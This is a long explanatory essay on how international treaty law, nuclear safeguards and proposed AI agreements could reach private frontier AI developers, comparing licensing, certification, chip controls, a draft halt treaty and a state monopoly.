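# Private AI companies and treaties made for states: nuclear arms control, the climate regime and frontier AI

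## How treaties reach companies, and which companies hold frontier AI

States govern dangerous technologies internationally mainly through treaties, which place duties on states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states agreed not to have nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. The climate regime has the same basic form. States that joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 must give each other plans and reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and each regulates its own power stations, factories and airlines through its own law.

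Governments built and kept the first nuclear weapons, but a few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), hold it and decide who may use it. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its main asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Its main need is compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity. These companies are private in the sense that no state owns them, even if their shares trade on a stock exchange.

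Many proposals for governing AI start from bodies that states built for other purposes. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) counts the IAEA and the climate regime's scientific panel among the popular candidates. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One objection to the analogy, Hatz notes, is that non-state actors play a large role in AI research and development. Hatz replies that even a mismatch can be useful if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. How much the private company matters depends first on ordinary treaty law.

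### Why a treaty binds states

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A companion text, the *Vienna Convention* (1986), adds international organisations, meaning organisations of governments. Neither definition includes companies.

Under Article 34 of the 1969 convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. So if the home state of a frontier AI developer stays out of an AI treaty, the treaty gives that state no duty to restrain the developer, however many other states have joined. States can still write a role for companies into a treaty, but they have to do so deliberately.

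After a company's home state joins a treaty, the state usually still has to pass a law to bind the company. The law might require a licence, open a site to inspectors or punish a false report. In some countries, courts can apply certain treaty rules directly, but a promise to "ensure" or "prevent" something nearly always needs a statute, because a court cannot fine a company for breaking a rule addressed to a government.

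A state can make such laws on two main grounds, territory and nationality. It may regulate what anyone does on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it incorporated. The state's power to enforce these laws is narrower, because its officials may search premises or seize equipment on foreign soil only with the host state's permission. For example, the United States could forbid an American company to train a certain model anywhere in the world, but it could send inspectors to the company's servers in another country only if that country's government agreed.

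Domestic politics does not excuse a country that fails at this step. International law treats the acts of a province or a federal state as acts of the whole country, even where the constitution gives the central government no power over them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, applied this rule to the United States in a 1999 case about an execution that only the governor of Arizona had the authority to stop. If Texas blocked an inspection that the federal government had promised by treaty, the United States would be in breach.

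### When a state answers for a company

Attribution is the legal rule that determines when an act counts as the act of a state. The acts of private people and companies generally do not count, but there are exceptions. For example, if a private railway company has police powers and its guards use them to detain a passenger, the detention is an act of the state, though the company's ticket sales are not.

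A company's act also counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in the conduct at issue. Courts have applied this test strictly. In 1986 the ICJ held that abuses by the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, were not acts of the United States. The United States had heavily subsidized the rebels and had general influence over them, but it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A UN criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", though it was deciding a different legal question. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself either. An international tribunal declined to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the state because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

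Buying a developer's models and speeding up permits for its data centres does not make the developer's releases acts of the government. But if the government tells the developer to use one of its models to break into a foreign network, the intrusion is the government's act.

Most harm from a private AI system would not be legally attributable to a state, so the state's responsibility would depend on its own conduct. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from causing certain harms. Roma Tre University (2025) describes it as an obligation of conduct, meaning that the state must make the effort but need not guarantee the outcome. A state can therefore be in breach even if no harm has yet occurred. According to the university, the duty arises wherever the state has some actual or potential control or influence over the private actor.

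In the classic case, fumes from the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging land in the American state of Washington. The 1935 convention behind the *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* records one government's complaint to the other, and the company was not a party to the convention. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. They held Canada responsible and required it to make the smelter comply, so the ruling reached the company through its own government.

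Later cases clarify what reasonable steps involve. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) concerned mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The European Society of International Law's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* explains that the court's standard of diligence includes administrative control over public and private operators, and procedural steps such as assessing impacts and consulting the states at risk. Uruguay lost on procedure because it had not properly informed and consulted Argentina, but it won on substance. The court also held that information from the mills' private operators could not replace the information that Uruguay itself owed. By the same reasoning, if a treaty required a government to notify other governments, a safety report published by an AI company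 would not fulfil that duty.

Whether states already owe such diligence over AI is debatable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life that they do. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory, and the paper extends this to any threat to life, including one from AI development. The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports a similar duty for emissions. But the extension to AI is an inference from environmental cases, and those cases show how hard a claim is to prove. The Trail arbitrators required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence of injury. The fumes in that case came from a known chimney, whereas an AI system may do its damage through copies in several countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds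 that scholars and institutions have barely worked out who is responsible, or who should pay, when AI harm crosses borders. The duty also does little to prevent irreparable harm, since other states usually learn of a lapse in diligence only after something has gone wrong.

### What states promised in the Global Digital Compact, and what they asked of companies

In September 2024 the members of the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology that includes AI. It is not a treaty, so even the states' promises in it create no legal obligation. States commit to making their digital legislation comply with international law, including human rights law, by 2030, but, as Chesterman points out, they merely "call on" technology companies to respect international human rights and principles. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page likewise describes the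 Compact as committing governments and calling on everyone else.

The General Assembly had used similar language in March 2024, in its first resolution on regulating AI. It encouraged the private sector "to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", which already bind companies.

This wording reflects the structure of the law more than timidity. An assembly of states can make commitments for its members, but it has no authority to make them for a company that has no seat and has not consented. The drafters could have promised to make companies comply through national law, which would have been a stronger commitment on AI safety, but few governments were ready for that. Chesterman found neither appetite nor money for an ambitious new institution at the summit that adopted the Compact.

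### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in the United States, offer the strongest models the public can use. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind, and they release many of their models as open weights, which anyone may download and run. Regulators face a different problem with these models, because neither the developer nor its government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

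The supply chain is at least as concentrated. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used to train large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the data-centre capacity that other developers rent.

The leading developers also have stronger models that they use internally and have not released. This is awkward for a treaty because product rules usually take effect when a company sells or publishes something, but a model that stays inside the company can still be stolen, act on the company's own systems, and help build its successor. Outsiders know roughly what the company tells them about such a model.

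Universities and public laboratories no longer counterbalance companies in AI development. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models on Stanford University's list, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026).

Companies and states control different things. The developer decides what to train, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. No government makes those choices for it in the ordinary course of business, and few officials have the information to make them well. States hold the means of making a choice expensive or impossible:

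- They control the supply of chips. American export controls on advanced semiconductors have limited who can train a frontier model at all.
- They control access to markets, and can attach conditions to selling there.
- They are large customers. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic quarrelled in public over the company's wish to keep its model out of lethal decisions and mass domestic surveillance.
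- They have criminal law, with the power to search offices, freeze assets and imprison executives. No company has an equivalent.

States do not always keep the controls they adopt. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips. Chesterman takes the episode as a sign of how contingent state power is. It is better evidence about a state's will to regulate than about its capacity, because a new government dropped the rule without the companies having shown that they could defy it.

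### Is the main divide between states, or between states and companies?

Writers on AI and world politics commonly describe a contest between the United States and China, sometimes adding the European Union. Others focus on the gap between rich and poor countries. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives and more than a hundred were party to none. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the most important divide may be a third, between public and private power.

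Chesterman argues that users have an interest in restraint but can't impose it on the companies, which could restrain themselves but have no interest in doing so when it reduces their profits. Governments might impose restraint, but outside the European Union they have hesitated to legislate for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and when they have sued technology companies under existing law, the companies' lawyers have outmatched theirs. International organisations are a poor substitute because many are ill-suited to direct participation by companies and some oppose it outright. Chesterman's historical parallel is the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Britain dissolved it in 1858 and took over its territories and troops.

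*Architecture Without an Architect*, the later essay, reviews a 600-page book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Chesterman objects to the book's use of the word "we", which appears more than 400 times, because explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why the people with power would create it. Chesterman gives more weight here to what states can still do, and argues that the difficulty is that states and companies have different kinds of power and little reason to use them towards a common end. A few firms in a few jurisdictions hold the chokepoints of frontier AI.

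If a few firms in a few countries hold the chokepoints, then a few governments could reach nearly all of them, which is a better starting position than the climate regime had with its millions of emitters. Chesterman's own examples include China's use of state power to break up some of its largest technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. Other governments hesitate largely because they are rivals. A government that fears falling behind goes easy on its national champions, so the divide between states helps sustain the divide between states and companies. Chesterman argues persuasively that a treaty cannot treat companies as passive objects of state policy, because they hold the knowledge and make the daily decisions, but the essays do not establish that the companies are beyond the reach of their home states.

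### The example company

The treaty models are easier to compare using one hypothetical developer. The company is incorporated and headquartered in the United States. It trains its models at two sites, one in Texas and one in a Gulf state, where it rents another company's servers. It sells access to its models in the European Union. It also has a stronger, unreleased model, with copies of the weights at both sites.

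| Part of the business | Who has authority over it | Where that authority runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in the United States | The US government, by territory and nationality | US officials need permission to inspect sites abroad |
| Training in Texas | Federal and Texas authorities | A dispute between them does not excuse the United States under a treaty |
| Training in the Gulf state | The Gulf state, over the site and the owner of the servers; the United States, over the developer | The developer can move the weights out over a network |
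| Sales in the European Union | The EU and its member states | Market rules have little hold on a model that nobody sells there |
| The unreleased model | The United States, and the Gulf state for the copy on its territory | Neither may know what the model can do |

Suppose thieves copy the unreleased model from the Gulf site and use it to shut down hospitals in a country with no connection to the company. The attack is not an act of the United States or the Gulf state, since neither instructed or controlled the thieves. The injured country would have to argue that one or both governments failed to exercise due diligence, because they could have required better security and did not take reasonable steps. Each government could blame the other, since the site is in the Gulf state but the company is American. A treaty could settle each government's duties in advance, but it would bind only the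 states that join it, and the company would owe only what their laws required.

Five positions compete over how to deal with such a company:

- States could agree on rules among themselves and apply them through national law, with international inspectors to check, as they do for civil nuclear material.
- Governments could take frontier AI out of private hands altogether and run it as a state monopoly, singly or together.
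- On the climate pattern, companies would make public pledges alongside the plans of states, and national law would turn some of those pledges into duties.
- Private assessors could test and certify developers, working to standards or codes that a government has approved.
- Companies could have a legal place of their own in an international body, with rights and obligations that do not pass through a national government first.

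## A treaty among states, applied to companies by national law: the nuclear safeguards model

Private companies have run nuclear power stations under an international treaty for half a century, although the treaty places no obligations on them. This record is the best argument that states can govern frontier AI developers by agreeing on rules among themselves and legislating at home. A nuclear company cannot operate without a licence, and it cannot buy uranium or enrichment equipment abroad unless governments permit the sale. Governments can attach the treaty's conditions to these permissions, and the company has to meet the conditions or close.

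### From the treaty to the plant operator

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. Under Article III, every other party agrees to accept IAEA safeguards on its civil nuclear material, which consist of accounting, reporting and inspection. These safeguards apply whether a government ministry or a listed company owns the material.

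Each of these states then signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all of a state's civil nuclear work, on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government is therefore responsible for meeting the agreement's terms even when a plant is private or foreign-owned.

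The agreement requires the state to run a national system of accounting and control. The system divides each plant into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. It needs procedures for weighing material, taking a physical inventory, and explaining why a receiver's figure differs from the sender's. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers this work at the level of the balance area, the facility and the state.

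States apply their treaty duties to companies through national law. The law forbids anyone to hold nuclear material without a licence, and the licence requires the operator to follow the accounting rules. The operator keeps the ledgers and reports to the national authority, which reports to the IAEA. An operator that falsifies a ledger can lose its licence or face prosecution under national law, even though it has no obligations to the IAEA under the treaty.

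Finally, IAEA inspectors visit the plant. They compare the ledgers with the state's reports, count and sample the material, and check seals and cameras. One of their main results is the amount of "material unaccounted for". Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If the inspectors find 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap.

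If the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted, its Board of Governors takes the matter up with the government, not the company. The Board can call on the state to act and can report it to the UN Security Council. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), a legal summary, notes that the treaty, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no compliance procedure of its own.

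Investor-owned utilities in Germany, Spain and Japan ran reactors on these terms for decades. Companies also enrich uranium under safeguards, though enrichment can produce bomb material as well as fuel. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, whose main shareholders are the country's power companies, enriches uranium at Rokkasho in northern Japan. Urenco, which has plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, belongs to German utilities and the British and Dutch governments.

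In the European Union, the Euratom Treaty lets the European Commission inspect and punish operators directly. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months after it had exported nuclear material by mistake. Most of the world has nothing like Euratom and depends on national authorities.

Nuclear safeguards have had limits that matter for AI. For decades, inspectors mainly checked what states had declared. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and the IAEA discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency now also looks for undeclared material, and has wider powers to do so in states that have accepted an additional protocol.

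The other limit is that Article III does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Two of the five, the United States and China, have the leading AI developers. Both have volunteered some civil plants for inspection, but they decide which plants are eligible. The evidence that private companies comply comes largely from countries such as Japan and Germany, whose governments wanted to prove that they were not building a bomb. It shows that a willing state can make its companies comply, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a great power whose government would rather not know what its companies are doing.

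### The private suppliers of the Khan network

Safeguards start with a licensed operator and its nuclear material, so they do little to control an engineering company that handles no uranium itself but makes parts for someone who does.

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used them in Pakistan's enrichment programme, which he led. Later he and a group of businesspeople sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with help from suppliers in Europe, South Africa, Turkey, Dubai and Malaysia. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made thousands of centrifuge parts and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying the parts to Libya.

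Some of this trade broke no law in the country where it took place. Malaysian police cleared the company, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on exports of such goods until 2010. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its president pardoned Khan the day after Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

The Security Council responded that April with Resolution 1540. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those that had stayed out of the treaties. Each state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid private people and companies to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports and account for sensitive materials.

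Even in an emergency, the Council ordered governments to pass laws and left it to them to regulate companies. This extended the duty to countries that had not been bound by it, but could not ensure that their laws were equally good. Governments have wide discretion over what is "appropriate", and the Council committee that reviews their reports cannot punish them. Malaysia took six years to pass its law, but courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland convicted several of Khan's suppliers between 2007 and 2012.

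An AI treaty limited to the few countries with frontier developers would have a similar gap. A chip smuggler or a buyer of stolen weights could work from a country that had no law against it because it had never seen a need for one. The Security Council could impose a duty on all states at once, as it did in 2004, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed the resolution.

### Rules for large training runs, with an agency and a chip agreement behind them

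Several proposals would build the same chain for AI, with chips in place of uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions. One is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models. The other three follow the nuclear model closely.

The company would deal mainly with its national regulator. The rules would apply to training runs above a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a calculation. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

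Belfield expects the duties to grow stricter. At first, a developer would notify the government before a large training run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that nuclear plants already have to make, and eventually it might need approval to start. It would also report how it protects its weights from theft, and might later have to meet fixed security levels, of which the research organisation RAND has defined five. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met the third level, which should stop cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable state.

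Data centres would report how customers use their chips. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run. Independent testers would examine the model before release, and the regulator could demand more safety work or refuse permission. Under Belfield's proposal, a company that rejects these rules would not be allowed to accumulate the chips that a frontier run needs.

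An International AI Agency would then check that countries apply comparable rules, looking at firms and facilities as well as laws. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of the technology. It could start by comparing what a company has published with what the company promised and what government testers found. On-site inspection would come much later. The IAEA opened in 1957 and did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

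The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, copies another part of Article III, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without safeguards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Nvidia and its resellers would be subject to export licences and a registry of sales, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from only six companies. Developers that moved to a country with lax rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven, could not get the chips there. Existing stock would not be enough for long, since each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.

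When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export controls on chips, which are the scheme's means of pressure, have been more durable than the national regulation they are supposed to support.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the international body further from the developer. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each country has put the agreed standards into law and can enforce them. The country's own regulator would inspect companies. The proposal borrows from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries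 whose controls are weak.

A developer would meet the scheme as a set of national licences:

- It would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as an example. Before training, it would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware.
- It would need a licence as a company, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- Any data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

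If a country failed certification, trade restrictions would hurt its companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Sanctions often fail because every state would rather leave the cost of punishing to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that did not enforce them would lose its own. They concede that the arrangement could collapse if a large market left and others followed.

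A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but only the country could impose penalties. Countries with leading developers would keep foreign inspectors out, which lowers the risk that rivals learn how those developers train their models.

The United States could probably accept this version most easily, because American officials would supervise American companies. For the same reason, it gives other governments the least direct evidence. They would know that a competent regulator exists, but would have to trust what it reports about an individual model. The trade penalties would also be harder to enforce on models than on chips, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a model's answers cross borders over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software. If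 a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, there are no exports of that model to ban.

### A draft treaty that would halt frontier training

Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, would let frontier development continue under supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, wants governments to stop it. The institute believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep AI below that level, possibly for decades.

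The institute's supporters can also point to treaty language. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places every duty on states and still leaves private developers very little room:

| Article | What the state must do | Effect on a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction | The developer's main long-term project may become illegal |
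| IV | Ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23, by "any entity within its jurisdiction" | It cannot train a new frontier model |
| IV | Report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance | It must hand over its training code, and an international agency may pause the run |
| V and VII | Place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared site, under continuous monitoring | It cannot keep private control of its data centres |
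| IX | Create or empower an agency that penalises banned research, and change the law where necessary | Its researchers and managers face penalties at home |
| X | Protect whistleblowers, and open a suspected site within 24 hours | It cannot use a secrecy agreement to silence staff who report a violation |

These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, which came out in January 2025. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rules on data centres would also apply to many universities and ordinary businesses.

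Under Article XII, a state could take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that someone elsewhere was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These include sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack, and the target could be in a country that never joined. Another state might therefore attack a company's data centre because the company's own government had failed to control the company. This is far harsher than anything in the other two schemes.

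The draft answers the narrow objection that a treaty among states has no wording that covers private companies. The phrase "prohibit and prevent" is enough, provided that each state then passes a criminal law and enforces it. The draft does not answer the political objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

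### What governments have signed, and what Britain now proposes

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is more flexible about companies than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is about nuclear operators.

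Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later. Negotiators settled on this clause after the United States resisted automatic coverage of the private sector.

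One party could therefore write binding duties for a developer into law while another relied on guidance and existing consumer protection for the same developer, and both would comply. The convention also excludes national defence, and it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A powerful model that stays inside the company could easily fall within that exemption. States were able to agree on a treaty that mentions private AI companies, but only by letting each government decide how much to require of them.

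Britain has proposed a global agreement more focused on frontier AI. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an honest broker for a deal through the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

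At least two of the guardrails would place specific requirements on companies, but the proposal does not yet include steps to bind them. G20 declarations are political promises, and the G20 has no inspectors. The Prime Minister's Office asks companies to be transparent and offers them evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. At home, the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

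There is a case for reaching an international agreement before passing national laws, since companies sell in many countries and common standards would spare them conflicting rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came before many of the national systems that now carry it out. But it legally bound its parties to conclude safeguards agreements by a deadline. If the Compact contains no comparable promise to legislate, companies will be free to treat its guardrails as advice.

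### The example company

The three AI schemes would treat the example company's sites, sales and unreleased model as follows:

| Part of the business | Belfield | Trager and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next frontier run in Texas | The US regulator reviews a safety case and may refuse approval | The company needs US licences, and the international body checks the US regulator | The United States must forbid it |
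| Rented site in the Gulf | The Gulf state gets new chips only if the agency finds it compliant | The Gulf state licenses the server owner, and needs certification to keep its access to markets and chips | International monitors watch the chips continuously |
| Unreleased model | The government learns of it before training starts | The development licence covers it even if the company never sells it | The company may keep it, but can do little further training |
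| Sales in the EU | EU rules apply, in line with shared standards | The EU bars products that rely on AI from uncertified countries | Sales of existing models may continue |

Both governments would have duties over the Gulf site, the Gulf state because the site is on its territory and the United States because the developer is American. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear safeguards agreement's wording, "within its territory, under its jurisdiction", it would cover both governments, and neither could avoid its duty by blaming the other. The Gulf state would have to license the building and let inspectors in, while the United States would decide whether its company could train there.

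The copied weights are harder to safeguard. Under the IAEA's model agreement, when uranium moves between countries, the agency ends safeguards on it in the sending state once the receiving state has taken responsibility for it. This works because the uranium is only in one place at a time. But when the company sends its weights from Texas to the Gulf, the original copy stays in Texas, so two governments each have a copy to protect.

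An AI treaty would need its own rule for this. It could make each state responsible for the security of every copy on its territory, and the developer's home state responsible for deciding where copies may go. If thieves then took the model from the Gulf site, the Gulf state would have to show that it had enforced the security standard, and the United States would have to show that it had good reason to allow the transfer. This would settle much of the argument over due diligence that the two governments could otherwise have after an attack. A third country in which the thieves ran the model would have no obligations under the treaty unless it had joined, so the treaty would also need something like Resolution 1540.

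### American and Chinese enforcement, and the power to refuse

A treaty that works through national law depends on how well national regulators enforce it, and the American and Chinese regulators would matter most. If one country enforced the rules strictly and the other did not, the strict country's companies would be at a disadvantage. A government that wanted to cheat could also leave a private company unsupervised and later describe the violation as the company's own crime. That excuse was harder to use in agreements about missiles, which governments owned themselves.

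Scher and colleagues assume that the two countries will not trust each other, so they would put inspectors at data centres and let each government use its own intelligence services to check the other. Belfield recounts that the Cold War arms control agreements of the early 1970s also relied on satellites and other intelligence, because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its soil. Satellites can be used to find a large data centre by its buildings and heat, but not to determine reliably whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore need on-site access much earlier than those agreements did.

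The great powers may also want different things from an AI treaty. The nuclear-weapon states clearly shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, which made it easier to support the IAEA. Trager and colleagues see less agreement over AI, and expect some governments to treat monitoring as a chance to learn about rivals' technology. They still find some shared interests, such as avoiding a global catastrophe and denying dangerous models to small groups.

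Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one. Such an agency would be easier to build, but it could not slow its members much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead of that size might leave time for licensing, testing and security rules, but it would not allow a long halt.

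A related objection is that the few states with frontier developers can veto the whole arrangement by staying out. The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave three states this power, since it could enter into force only after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats on its 15-member council but no veto there, and a simple majority can order an inspection. The lack of a veto matters less than it seems, because any party may withdraw on a year's notice. The draft would require a departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing that after deciding to leave.

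Other countries have some leverage, because the chip industry depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and the European Union can set conditions for entry to its market. They could put real pressure on the Gulf state in the example, but much less on the United States, which designs most of the chips and, as Belfield notes, guarantees the defence of its East Asian suppliers. If the United States refused, the model would therefore fail for most frontier developers. So would a treaty that named those developers directly, because it too would need American consent.

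### Software moves more easily than uranium

Belfield argues that inspectors from an "IAEA for AI" could monitor how a frontier model is made, because a training run needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield is replying to critics who say that inspectors cannot weigh software as they can uranium, and accepts their point about finished models. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest run could draw five gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

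The reply is convincing for the next frontier training run, but it weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to require even a report under the institute's draft treaty. This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods. That restriction would be much harder to enforce through company licences, because the evidence may be an idea in a researcher's head.

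Belfield's reply does not help with weights that have already left the developer's control. Nuclear accounting detects theft because the stolen material is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory still balances. A developer could look for unusual transfers out of its network, but that would be its own security monitoring, with no equivalent to the annual count by nuclear inspectors.

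Chip controls might also fail to stop a thief from using a stolen copy of a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100 chips, and the draft treaty leaves a cluster of that size unmonitored. The thief could not serve millions of customers with such a cluster, but might not need to. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Inspectors at the large data centres would never see these small clusters, so the police in each country would have to find them.

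## Taking frontier AI out of private hands: the state monopoly model

Inspectors would have much less to look for if the law barred private companies from training frontier models. Under a state monopoly, only the government may own or operate a technology. The argument for a state monopoly on AI starts from how nuclear disarmament worked. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their land-based missiles of short and intermediate range, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The missiles belonged to the two countries' armed forces, so each government could order their destruction without any risk that shareholders would sue to stop it.

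A government that promised today to limit AI models would be promising to limit something private companies own. Those companies know more about the models than the government does, and they could lose a great deal of money. On this view, talks about frontier AI cannot get far until governments own it.

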